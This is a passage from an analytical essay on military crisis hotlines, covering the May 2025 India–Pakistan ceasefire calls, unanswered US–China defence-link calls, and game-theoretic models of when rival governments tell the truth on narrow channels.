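| 8:30 a.m. | Washington publishes a summary of a call between Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
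| 9:15 a.m. | The Pakistani DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, tries the hotline, but Ghai does not take the call |
| 10:38 a.m. | According to one Indian journalist, Pakistan raises its fear of an attack on Karachi port in a short call |
| About 11:00 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says no nuclear meeting is scheduled, and Indian officials begin their daily briefing |
| About 11:30 a.m. | Washington publishes a summary of a call between Rubio and Jaishankar |
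| Just after noon | Pakistan asks for a hotline conversation again, this time through its mission in New Delhi |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two DGMOs speak briefly |
| 3:35 p.m. | They speak again and agree to stop fighting at 5:00 p.m. |
| 5:25 p.m. | President Trump announces the ceasefire |
| About 6:00 p.m. | India announces it |

Ghai gave his account of the call in The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). He said he was reviewing the previous night's events with his staff when a hotline message arrived asking whether he was willing to talk. Abdullah then proposed that they cease hostilities. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said they had agreed to "stop all firing and military action on land, air and sea", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

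That morning, the same official had called Pakistani claims about damage to Indian bases a "tissue of lies" (Misri 2025, *Foreign Secretary's Statement*). He had good grounds, because the Pakistani military's spokesman had alleged overnight that India had fired six missiles into its own state of Punjab, and there seems to be no evidence for this. That afternoon India accepted the same military's word on a ceasefire. India did not need to trust Pakistan much, because it would soon see whether Pakistan stopped firing and could resume its own fire if Pakistan did not.

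The firing didn't stop at once, and within hours India was reporting shelling and drones. On 11 May Ghai sent a hotline message complaining of the violations and threatening to answer any more "fiercely and punitively". Open Magazine reports that the violations then ceased. The DGMOs talked again on 12 May and agreed to consider reducing troops near the border. Pakistan's foreign minister confirmed the call in Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025). On 14 May each country returned a captured border guard, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

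### Who asked for the ceasefire

Jaishankar told parliament that he had told every foreign caller that Pakistan had to ask for the fighting to stop, and that the request "must come through the designated channel of DGMOs" (Jaishankar (2025), in *Statement by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar on the special discussion*). Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said instead that India had asked for a ceasefire on the night of its first strikes, and that Pakistan answered on 10 May, after it had retaliated and other countries had intervened (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan never requested ceasefire*, 2025).

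These accounts overlap more than the two governments admit, and the dispute is mainly over which army looked weaker. In both, India approached Pakistan after the first strikes, and Pakistan refused and promised to retaliate. Ghai called his message an explanation and Chaudhry called it a request for a ceasefire, but a message that India had struck its targets and wanted to go no further could be read as either. Chaudhry did not deny that Abdullah spoke to Ghai on 10 May.

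The American role is also in dispute. Trump said the United States had mediated the ceasefire, but Modi told him in June that it had played no part (Kapoor 2025, *Modi to Trump*). The Wire, an Indian news site, concluded that the DGMOs settled the mechanics themselves but talked only because Washington had pushed both governments to do so. The Stimson Center reconstruction supports this, since Rubio seems to have secured Pakistan's agreement in principle before the two officers spoke. International Crisis Group (2025) likewise thinks outside powers were critical in May and will be needed again. The argument over who had wanted the ceasefire continued in 2026 in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper.

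Because a Pakistani general had called an Indian one to stop the war, India could say that Pakistan had asked for the ceasefire and that nobody had mediated. This made the call more politically damaging for Pakistan, because placing it looked like an admission of defeat, and Ghai, the Indian general, described the conversation to reporters the next day. American and Soviet admirals had found it easier to admit faults at their yearly naval reviews because the press never heard about them.

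Indian politicians faced a similar political risk. A week after the ceasefire, Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, accused the government of telling Pakistan about the strikes at their start, called this "a crime", and asked how many aircraft India had lost as a result. The foreign ministry replied that the message was sent after the strikes began. A future Indian government will remember this if it wants to send an early reassurance.

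### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Crisis channels exist for this sort of event. India wanted no fight and had a line to the Pakistani army that was open day and night. Yet Sethi writes that neither side used it, as far as is publicly known. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan's military had disclosed it to the press.

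India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but that August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Much like the Russian defence ministry after the Black Sea incident later that year, India had blamed equipment for its personnel's actions but seems to have told the truth about its intentions.

The reason nobody called is uncertain. The air force had fired the missile, while the hotline connects the two armies, and Indian officers may not have known at first where it had landed. They may also have hoped that Pakistan would keep quiet. A separate 2004 agreement provided for a line between the foreign ministries to reduce nuclear risks, including misunderstandings over ballistic missile launches, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile. Sethi, who works at an air power institute in New Delhi, finds none of this a good excuse and argues that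 common sense should have led either side to call. Pakistan did not retaliate, so the silence did no lasting harm. If the missile had been fired during the May 2025 crisis, Pakistani officers would have had much less reason to wait for an explanation.

### Washington's lines to Beijing

The United States and China have more links on paper than India and Pakistan do. In January 1998 they signed an agreement on regular maritime safety talks, a looser counterpart to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and that April they announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. They announced a line between their defence ministries in November 2007, signed the agreement in February 2008, and opened the line that April. They have since added video to the defence line, signed two memoranda in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe conduct, and set up separate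 lines for incidents in space and for cybercrime.

The defence link is not strictly a hotline, because an American call goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the Beijing compound where China's leaders work, and staff there can decide whether to pass it on to the military. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, said that the couple of times the Americans had used the line, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

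Most of the calls in the table come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an essay by two specialists on Chinese foreign policy. The 2009 case comes from *The Washington Times* (2020).

| Year | Incident | What happened to the American message |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin, the Chinese leader, refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
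| 2001 | An American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Five Chinese vessels shadow the surveillance ship *Impeccable* | It passes from the Pacific command to the embassy, then to the foreign ministry, and finally to the military |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledge radio requests for its return, then ignore them |
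| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart on the defence link and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, visits Taiwan | Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | American forces shoot down a Chinese balloon | Wei Fenghe, the defence minister, refuses Austin's call |

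The collision of 1 April 2001 killed the Chinese pilot, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where its 24 crew were held for eleven days. No defence link existed yet, so the 12-hour delay was the Chinese foreign ministry's. The balloon incident is a better test of the military hotline, because the link had by then been running for almost fifteen years and American officials thought they had set it up for just such an event. The Chinese defence ministry declined to talk, saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

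By then China had formally cut back its military contacts. On 5 August 2022, in response to Pelosi's visit, its foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The announcement did not mention the telephone link, but Austin's experience six months later suggests that the omission made little difference.

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume military communication when they met in California in November 2023. The two countries' most senior officers spoke by video the following month, but the regional commanders, who would have to handle a collision in the South China Sea, did not speak until September 2024.

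### The seat-belt objection

Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". A driver with a seat belt has less to fear from a crash and may drive faster. Similarly, a hotline that keeps collisions from escalating makes it less risky for the United States to fly surveillance missions close to China, and China wants those missions to stop.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose American aircraft fly ten patrols a month, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a serious crisis, and a good hotline halves that chance. If the United States then flies 25 patrols, the monthly risk rises from about 10 in a thousand to about 12.5. If it flies only 15, the risk falls to about 7.5, but China may still feel worse off and reasonably reject the hotline, because it objects to the patrols themselves as well as to the danger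 of a crash.

The United States also stands to gain more than China from such arrangements. In 1972 American and Soviet ships were harassing and spying on each other, so both navies benefited from restraint, whereas Chinese aircraft seldom patrol off California. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States in building these arrangements. Some danger is useful to the weaker side because it may make the stronger side keep its distance. Chinese officials say that the real cause of instability is Washington's refusal to respect their country's political system and "core interests", and that talk of hotlines distracts from it.

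The objection depends on American planners flying more when they feel protected by a working line, and there is little sign that they do. The EP-3 was on patrol in 2001, seven years before the defence link opened. In December 2022, with the maritime talks cancelled, another American surveillance aircraft was over the South China Sea when a Chinese fighter came within about 20 feet of it. If patrols continue at much the same rate with or without a working line, China only increases its risk by refusing to answer. But nobody outside the Pentagon knows how its planners weigh that risk, so this evidence is only suggestive.

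China sometimes takes the risks itself. Its pilots chose to fly close to American aircraft, and one of them died in a collision in 2001. In 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace, and Beijing refused to talk over the defence link, although an explanation might have helped it more than Washington. The objection that hotlines encourage American risk-taking, as a seat belt might encourage a speeding driver, does not easily explain that refusal. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a government that wants leverage may prefer to keep its rival guessing, whoever caused the incident.

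The objection is stronger against rules of conduct than against emergency calls, because rules can seem to accept that the patrols are legitimate, while answering a call after a collision concedes much less. Even so, a reputation for not answering may make the next patrol look more dangerous to the Americans, which is the effect that those who raise the objection want.

### Officers who cannot answer

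Another explanation is institutional rather than strategic. In the Chinese system, information and orders flow mainly downwards, and an officer who talked to the Americans on his own initiative could face a charge of foreign influence. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody wants to speak until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline works poorly in such a system because whoever answers has to say something before the leaders have decided.

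India's director general of military operations can call a direct counterpart in Pakistan. Anil Bhatt, who held the post during a 2017 border standoff with China, told Open Magazine that the Chinese army has no equivalent and that talks at any level need an interpreter. The Indian and Chinese armies rely instead on local commanders' lines and border meetings.

The difference is partly one of degree, though. On 10 May 2025, four hours passed between Abdullah's first attempt to reach Ghai and their first conversation. India's official explanation is that Ghai was in meetings, but the Stimson Center reconstruction suggests that his government was deciding what he should say. Generals in a democracy also wait for instructions when a call might end a war, but Ghai's government took only hours, and everyone knew which officer would eventually answer.

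Internal procedure explains China's 12-hour delay in 2001 better than its refusal to talk in 2023, when the defence ministry gave a reason. It also fits poorly with the successful call in 2020, since Chinese officials can evidently respond when their leaders want the message. China feared an attack that year and wanted to hear that none was coming. Retired officers and scholars in unofficial meetings had already told the Pentagon about Beijing's fears, which gave the Chinese leadership time to prepare for Milley's call.

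One practical remedy is to replace the voice line with a text line. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes one that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing anyone to an answer. The Moscow–Washington hotline also began as a text line. But the Americans would learn from an acknowledgment only that someone had received the message. In 2016, the Chinese crew acknowledged the radio calls but still kept the drone.

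Freeman and McFarland also recommend a nonpartisan American official who would stay in post when presidents change, and quiet regular meetings like those the United States and China held from the 1950s, while neither recognised the other. Beijing has less reason to suspend low-profile contacts, because a suspension works as a protest only if people notice it.

North Korea has made the most systematic use of that kind of protest. More than 40 telephone lines have linked it to the South, and it cut them at least eight times between 1976 and 2021. It did so in 2013 as it renounced the Korean War armistice, in 2016 after the South shut down a joint industrial park, and in August 2021 over military exercises with the United States. Each time it later reconnected them, after almost two years for the 2016 break and about two months in 2021. It stopped answering again in April 2023. South Korean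 officials place routine calls at fixed hours, so they know within minutes when the North has stopped answering, and can usually guess why. Silence on the American line to Beijing is harder to interpret because the two sides rarely use it. An unanswered call may mean that Chinese officials are angry, that they have not decided how to respond, or that no one is there to pick up.

### The fear of a false call

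American officers also object that China could use a working line to deceive them. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times that China might encourage the Americans to depend on a line and then leave it unanswered in a crisis. American commanders would lose the first minutes of an attack trying to get through. Or a Chinese officer might answer and offer reassurances while the attack went ahead. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution warned of "happy talk" and faked voices.

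Commanders can reduce these dangers by continuing to defend themselves while they wait. After the Black Sea incident, Britain accepted the Russian explanation but still sent fighters with its next patrols. A commander can keep his aircraft on alert during a call and limit how long he waits. This reduces what a caller can gain by lying, but an honest caller may then be unable to stop the aircraft from taking off. Fixed terminals and agreed codes would help against faked voices.

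Patricia Kim, then at the US Institute of Peace, argued in the same article that countries need hotlines most when relations are bad, because that is when misperception is most likely. Her argument counters both the Chinese demand for a "proper atmosphere" and the American fear, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting Beijing to answer calls.

In early November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met his Chinese counterpart and announced that they would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual, since China has repeatedly negotiated new links after one crisis and ignored them in the next. On 26 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments said they would accelerate work on military crisis communications and create a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set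 up AI safety channel* (2026)). Neither government seems to consider the defence link they agreed to eighteen years earlier good enough.

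## Why a distrusted party may still tell the truth on a narrow channel

In December 1979 Brezhnev used the hotline to send Carter a false account of the invasion of Afghanistan. In November 2024 Russia sent Washington an accurate notice of a missile launch on the same day that Putin threatened the West on television. A government probably decides whether to lie by weighing what it would gain, how likely the other side is to find out, and what it would lose if caught. That explains the difference more simply than supposing that Moscow had become more honest.

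### When honesty pays

Suppose a government benefits from a crisis channel every year, because the other side believes its explanations and accidents stay small. Let *V* be the value of one year's use. The government cares a little less about next year than about this one, partly because the channel may not last that long. It therefore multiplies next year's benefit by a weight *d* between 0 and 1, the following year's by *d*², and so on. The channel's future is then worth:

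*V*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *V*·*d*/(1 − *d*)

Now suppose that a lie would bring a one-time gain of *g* over telling the truth. The other side finds out with probability *p*, and if it does, it never believes the channel again. The expected loss is *p* times the channel's future value, so honesty pays as long as:

*g* ≤ *p*·*V*·*d*/(1 − *d*)

If *V* is 1 and *d* is 0.95, the channel's future is worth 19 years of use. The table shows the results for a claim the listener can easily check and for one it can't.

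| Type of claim | Chance of discovery | Largest gain at which honesty pays | A lie worth 5 | A lie worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 0.9 | 17.1 | Does not pay | Pays |
| Uncheckable | 0.2 | 3.8 | Pays | Pays |

A government that could gain 5 by lying tells the truth on the first kind of channel and lies on the second, although the same people may run both. A lie that hides preparations for a surprise attack might gain it 50. It would then benefit from lying even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose only 19.

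The limit is the same for a government that plans to lie at every opportunity. It would gain *g* each year but keep the channel only until the other side caught it lying, and comparing its expected total with an honest government's gives the same inequality.

If a government thinks the channel will probably not outlast the year and lowers *d* to 0.5, the channel's future is worth only one year's use. Even a checkable claim then supports honesty only up to 0.9. The threat of war can therefore remove the reason for honesty just when the other side most needs the truth. But *V* may rise in a crisis, because a believed explanation could prevent a nuclear war. For a government that still hopes to avoid the war, this rise may matter more than the fall in *d*.

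Using the channel more often encourages honesty only if it makes the channel more useful or exposes lies sooner. If the two sides talk every month instead of every year, they have twelve times as many future exchanges to lose by lying, but each is worth about a twelfth as much, so the total value at stake hardly changes.

### What the condition assumes

The condition treats a government as one decision-maker who knows *g*, *p* and *V*. Real governments fit this description only roughly. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, the air force launched it and the army ran the hotline. Even individuals do not always calculate this way. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter paid laboratory subjects to play a game in which they could deter later challengers by building a reputation. Most built one and profited from it, but some did not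 respond to the incentive as the theory predicted.

A discovered lie probably does not end the channel for good. Carter knew that Brezhnev's message was dishonest, yet the United States kept the hotline. Closing it would have hurt the Americans too, so a threat to close it would not have been very believable.

The penalty for bluffing may instead be that others temporarily stop believing the bluffer. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori models diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that states play repeatedly under changing circumstances. In her model, a state can communicate honestly because it has a reputation for honesty to protect. If others catch it bluffing, it will have more trouble communicating and getting what it wants in the near future. Sartori developed the theory in her book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). She notes on MIT's *Research & Publications*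 page that the article's mathematics contains typing errors, and refers readers to the book's appendix.

A temporary penalty is a much weaker deterrent. If a caught liar loses the benefit of the channel for only five years, the limits in the example fall from 17.1 to 3.9 for a checkable claim and from 3.8 to 0.9 for an uncheckable one. A party can then expect to gain from a lie worth 5, whether or not the claim is checkable.

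The condition also assumes that the listener never mistakes an error for a lie. Miller observes that Johnson, who passed on Israeli assurances during the 1967 war, at times seemed "either uninformed or dissembling", and Kosygin could not easily tell which. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an honest mistake looks like a lie and ends the channel. The channel's future is then worth less to an honest party, and the limit for a checkable claim falls from 17.1 to about 8.3. Two navies that can review the film and charts of an incident together are less likely to make this mistake than two leaders who exchange a few paragraphs.

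Finally, a liar can lower *p* by choosing a different lie. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Villeval, 2021) reports an experiment in which people could tell some lies that the other party would later detect and others that they could always deny. When reputation mattered, they kept lying but switched to the deniable kind. A government can also mislead with true statements, as Brezhnev did when he wrote that the Afghan leadership had asked for troops. A channel with a good record may therefore attract careful half-truths, and a listener who checks only whether each sentence is true will miss them.

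### One reputation or several

The sender's incentives matter, but the listener must also decide what a lie told elsewhere implies about the next message on the channel.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, distinguished signals from indices. Signals are statements of intent that anyone can make easily. Indices, in Snyder's summary of the book (*Robert Jervis*, 2000), are evidence that is too difficult or too closely tied to the actor's nature to fake. Radar tracks and live-fire exercises are indices in this sense.

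A listener who thinks a government lies because of its character treats any lie it discovers as evidence of general dishonesty, and trusts the government's hotline messages no more than its speeches. The government then has one pooled reputation across all its channels. A listener who thinks a government lies because of incentives asks what it would gain by lying to them about this subject now, and gives each channel a separate reputation based on its own record.

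A pooled reputation sometimes makes a government more honest. Suppose the government in the example has one checkable channel and one uncheckable one, each worth 1 a year. With separate reputations, it will lie on the uncheckable channel if the lie is worth more than 3.8, so it tells the lie worth 5. With a pooled reputation, it would lose both channels if the lie were discovered, so the limit doubles to 7.6 and it doesn't tell the lie. But if a lie in its public statements is worth 50, the government will still tell it, and once the listener finds out, the listener will stop trusting the crisis channel too. Rivals can usually gain a lot by misleading each other in public, so a crisis channel between them depends on the listener keeping the reputations separate.

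Listeners do not always judge a party's honesty separately on each subject. According to Snyder, Jervis found that leaders tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they do, and underestimate how far those opponents are reacting to the leaders' own moves. Both habits make leaders more likely to explain an opponent's behaviour by its character. Carter, for example, said he disbelieved Brezhnev's message partly because of what Gromyko had told him about Ethiopia. At the Syria talks in Geneva, Colonel Hamilton instead looked to motive, telling his colleagues that the Russians lied because they were trying to win a war. In 1980 Soviet officers kept reminding their American guests that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan, in effect asking them to judge the navy on its own record.

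That request was easier to grant because the officers were not the people who had publicly defended the invasion. A leader who both speaks in public and uses a hotline has more trouble keeping the two reputations separate than a duty officer who only sends launch notices.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that an opponent's behaviour in other settings matters most before a crisis, when leaders have little other evidence. Once the crisis begins, they can watch the opponent's diplomacy and military preparations. The article is about reputations for standing firm rather than for honesty, but if the same holds for honesty, a reputation for dishonesty elsewhere would do more to stop rivals from setting up a channel than to stop them from believing messages sent over it in an emergency.

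A listener weighing the sender's incentives has to judge how far the two sides' interests diverge on the subject. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender can credibly give a range that contains the truth, and that these ranges can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

In a standard example, the sender knows a number, such as the danger posed by an unexplained flight, that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what the listener does and what that side wants. If the sender wants the listener to act as though the number were 0.01 higher than it is, the sender can credibly report which of up to seven ranges the number falls in. If the difference is 0.1, the sender can distinguish only two ranges, and at 0.25 or more the listener learns nothing.

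Keeping a channel narrow may help because it limits the parties to subjects on which their interests are close. The United States and Russia disagreed sharply about who should govern Syria, but neither wanted their aircraft to collide, and they limited the line to preventing collisions. When Russian commanders used it to discuss who should hold the east bank of the Euphrates, the two sides' interests were further apart, and American officers were right to believe them less.

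### Who else hears the message

Limiting the number of users also changes how much a government gains by lying, because governments often lie to one audience for the sake of another. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and faces two listeners, who each act on their own beliefs. The model leaves out reputation, so its result applies in addition to the condition above.

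The example below applies the model to a near collision between two aircraft. Each number is the value to a government of having one audience believe the truth instead of the opposite.

| What happened | Rival officers believe the truth | Home public believes the truth | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pilot was at fault | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| The rival's pilot was at fault | +2 | +5 | +7 |

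On a private line, the government gains 2 by telling the rival officers the truth in either case, so they can believe it. It would tell its own public that the rival was to blame, whatever had happened. If it must tell both audiences at once, it loses more at home by admitting fault than it gains abroad, so it blames the rival in both cases and the officers learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that if all statements at treaty talks or summits were public, the result might be "only vacuous posturing".

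Parties that distrust each other may be more candid when their exchanges stay private. The closed naval reviews were candid, and Russian officers kept answering the suspended line over Syria while the Pentagon stopped discussing it. After General Ghai publicly described the May 2025 call, the next Pakistani general who considers calling will know that the public in both countries may learn what he says.

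But a government is sometimes more honest in public than in secret. If the home public's −5 were only −1, the government would gain overall by admitting fault in front of both audiences, so it would tell the truth at home in order to be believed abroad. In other cases, a speaker is credible only in public. A government might want its enemy to think its losses were light and its ally to think they were heavy, so that the ally sends help. In private, it would tell each of them the convenient story. In public, a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, so its incentives to lie can cancel out.

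A speaker may also do best by telling neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for a promotion, both of whom will stay as long as neither knows who will get it. Beijing might sometimes stay silent after an incident for a similar reason, if silence keeps American commanders cautious while the Chinese public assumes that China was in the right.

Some laboratory evidence supports the general idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that speakers conveyed more information in games where honest communication was theoretically possible, and that adding a second listener changed what a speaker told the first.

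### The cases compared

The table compares the main channels with the condition. "Fit" refers to whether the parties were honest where lies were easy to catch or brought little gain, and dishonest elsewhere.

| Channel | Users and subject | Can the listener check? | Frequency of use | Known lies | In bad times | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Leaders, on wars and crises | Sometimes | Seldom | Soviet account of Afghanistan, 1979 | Stayed open | Partial |
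| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Duty officers, mainly on missile launches | Yes, by satellite | Daily | None in launch notices | Russia gave notice of a launch in 2024 | Good |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Crews and admirals, on the handling of ships and aircraft | Often, with film | Signals at sea, yearly reviews | None about incidents | Reviews continued through the 1980s | Good |
| US–Russia line over Syria | Air and ground staffs, on positions and strikes | Aircraft yes, ground forces poorly | Up to 20 calls a day | False reasons for shelling near the SDF, 2017; denial that Russians took part in an attack, 2018 | Worked through two announced suspensions | Good |
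| India–Pakistan army hotline | Heads of military operations, on the Line of Control and ceasefires | Firing yes, motives no | Weekly | Pakistani denials early in the Kargil war, 1999 | Used during Kargil, hardly at all from 7 to 9 May 2025 | Partial |
| US–China defence link | Defence ministries, on incidents and crises | Seldom put to the test | Rarely | None | Unanswered in 2022 and 2023 | Poor |

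The Syria line is the most useful case because much of the comparison falls within a single relationship. In the same months, Russian officers gave the Americans reliable information about their aircraft and false reasons for shelling the ground in front of the SDF. The governments and their general distrust were the same, but the chance of discovery differed, since the Americans could check claims about aircraft much more easily than claims about ground forces. The gains also differed, because the Russians had little to win by lying about where their aircraft were and a good deal to win by slowing the SDF. The case therefore supports the inequality as a whole but does not show how much of the difference in honesty came from *p* and how much from *g*.

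A distrusted party may tell the truth when a lie would be exposed quickly. When India accepted Pakistan's word on a ceasefire in May 2025, for example, a false promise would have come to light within hours.

Afghanistan fits the condition less well than it first appears to. It can explain why Brezhnev lied, since he had a great deal to gain. But he must have expected the Americans to see through the story, so *p* was close to 1, and the discovery did him little harm on the hotline. If the two governments made an exception for the defence of major policies, then each kind of message, such as a warning about an accident, has its own record of honesty, which a lie of a different kind leaves largely intact.

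The condition is weakest at explaining silence. It compares lying with telling the truth, and China's defence ministry did neither when it refused Austin's call in 2023. One could extend the condition by supposing that Chinese leaders place little or even negative value on the link because they think it makes American patrols safer. The threat of losing it would then not restrain them. But they did take Milley's reassuring call in 2020, so they seem to value some messages and not others. The condition also doesn't explain why the two armies apparently didn't talk during the Indian missile incident of 2022, when both had strong reasons to.

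The column of known lies includes only those that somebody discovered, and people discover lies mainly where claims are easy to check. Channels that carried claims nobody could check therefore probably look more honest in the table than they were. The evidence is also one-sided, since most witnesses to the American channels are American, and few had reason to record their own side's deceptions.

### Whether they would have told the truth anyway

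A sceptic could still doubt that a channel's track record does much to keep the parties honest. Russia wanted American officers to know that the missile of November 2024 was not the start of a nuclear attack. Lying would have hurt Russia, so the notice would have been true even if the two countries had expected never to speak again. The same goes for Johnson's message about the aircraft going to the USS *Liberty*. If channels survive only on subjects where the two sides' interests already align, those interests explain the honesty, and the threat of losing the channel adds nothing.

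The sceptic is right about most of the well-known successes. Evidence for the effect of the record has to come from cases where someone could have gained from a lie but told the truth. The naval reviews are a modest example. A Soviet admiral who admitted that his pilot had broken the rules gave up an argument he might have won by denying it, and he knew that he or a colleague would meet the same Americans again the next year. In 1967 Katzenbach told the Israeli ambassador that a false assurance would damage American credibility with Moscow. This is rare direct evidence that an official was thinking about the record during a crisis, although he was worried about a message already sent.

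There are explanations besides reputation for why private messages carry weight. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager discusses private, noncommittal German statements to Russia that changed what the Russians believed, even though Germany lost nothing by making them. He argues that Germany can hardly have staked its reputation on them, since they were too vague for anyone to catch it in a bluff. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, he describes several mechanisms by which adversaries can inform each other in private, of which Sartori's theory of reputation is only one. The honesty condition leaves out the others, so it may understate how much rivals can learn from each other.

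The channel can be necessary even when the parties' interests agree. Both the slow exchange of messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 and the delayed Russian call about the bombing near Deir ez-Zor in 2016 showed this.

### A record saved up for one deception

A good record can make a later lie more tempting. Suppose a false reassurance before an attack would be worth 60 if the victim fully believed it, and proportionately less if the victim had doubts. If the victim thinks the message has a one-in-four chance of being true, the lie is worth 15, which is below the limit of 17.1 for a checkable claim. After years of accurate notices, the victim may put the chance at nine in ten, which raises the lie's worth to 54, well above the limit.

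Routine honesty is poor evidence of what a government will do when the stakes are high. A government with no plans for an attack sends accurate launch notices because it gains nothing from false ones, while one that intends to deceive its rival someday sends them to keep the channel trusted until then. Since both would build the same record, even a thousand true notices should hardly change the rival's estimate of which kind of government it is dealing with. They are much better evidence that the next routine notice is true.

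None of the channels in the table is known to have been used for a decisive deception of this kind. That is only mildly reassuring, because the temptation arises only when a government is about to start a major war with the other side. Apart from Pakistan's covert move into Kargil, none of these pairs has fought such a war by surprise since the channels became established. Pakistan's officers did use the hotline to deny what they knew about Kargil, but India had already found the intruders and the denials gained them little.

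A listener can reduce the danger by basing its decisions on what a lie would gain at that moment, rather than on the length of the sender's record. It can believe a notice of a single test launch and still keep its early-warning crews at work, which lowers *g* without insulting the sender. If a false message would delay the listener's response by only a few minutes, the lie might be worth 5 instead of 54, and a checkable channel would support honesty again.

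### Counting wars that did not happen

The benefit of these channels is hard to measure because their successes attract little notice. An unanswered call becomes a news story, but a collision that two officers sort out by telephone may never be recorded in an archive.

There have also been too few incidents to measure a channel's effect reliably. Suppose that a crisis channel halved the risk that a serious incident leads to war, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 2,300 incidents with a channel and another 2,300 without one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer serious incidents between nuclear powers are on record, and governments did not set up channels at random. Two countries whose relations are improving are more likely both to agree on a hotline and to settle their next dispute peacefully, so a researcher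 can easily credit the hotline for a peaceful outcome that the better relations produced.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reviewed the case for funding hotlines and found a clear theory with little evidence behind it. It was uncertain even whether hotlines reduce or increase the risk of escalation. The two governments have never published a list of when they used the Moscow–Washington line, and the messages they have declassified may not be typical.

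The review classified the messages from the 1967 war, which are all public. Of the 21 messages, it counted 18 (85.7 per cent) as crisis management, one (4.8 per cent) as a threat or escalation, and two (9.5 per cent) as mixed or unclear. These categories describe what the senders were trying to do, and a leader may try to calm a crisis and fail. The one message classed as a threat or escalation may also have mattered more than the other 20 combined.

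Historians disagree even about that exchange. Desmond Ball thought the messages of 10 June 1967 might have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers. Miller, reading the same messages, concluded that the hotline "intensified the crisis" at one critical moment. Both interpretations are possible, because nobody knows what Kosygin would have done if an embassy had been his only way to send the threat.

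The evidence for another apparent success is weaker still. On 28 December 1984 a Soviet missile went astray and came down in Finland. Moscow is supposed to have used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake, but Founders Pledge found that the claim seems to go back to a report in a British tabloid. There is also no record that either side used the line during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, which the Soviet Union reportedly took for possible preparations for an attack.

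The case for paying for better channels therefore rests largely on how bad a nuclear war would be. Founders Pledge illustrated this with a rough calculation. It assumed a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, a one in five chance that such a war would grow from a million deaths to a billion, and a hotline sturdy enough to prevent one in a thousand of those escalations. The hotline would cut the chance of escalation only from 20 per cent to 19.98 per cent, but would save an expected 2,000 or so lives a year. Every input is a guess, and a hotline that raised the chance of escalation by the same amount would cause an equally large expected loss.

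Experiments could reduce the uncertainty a little. Founders Pledge proposed a game in which teams face the same imaginary nuclear crisis, with a working hotline for a randomly chosen group of teams and a broken one for the rest. It estimated that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000, and it knew of nobody who had run one. Players who face no real danger may behave more calmly than leaders would, or more recklessly. But researchers could run the game many times and know each time whether the hotline was working, which is impossible with real crises.

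## The US–China channel for AI incidents

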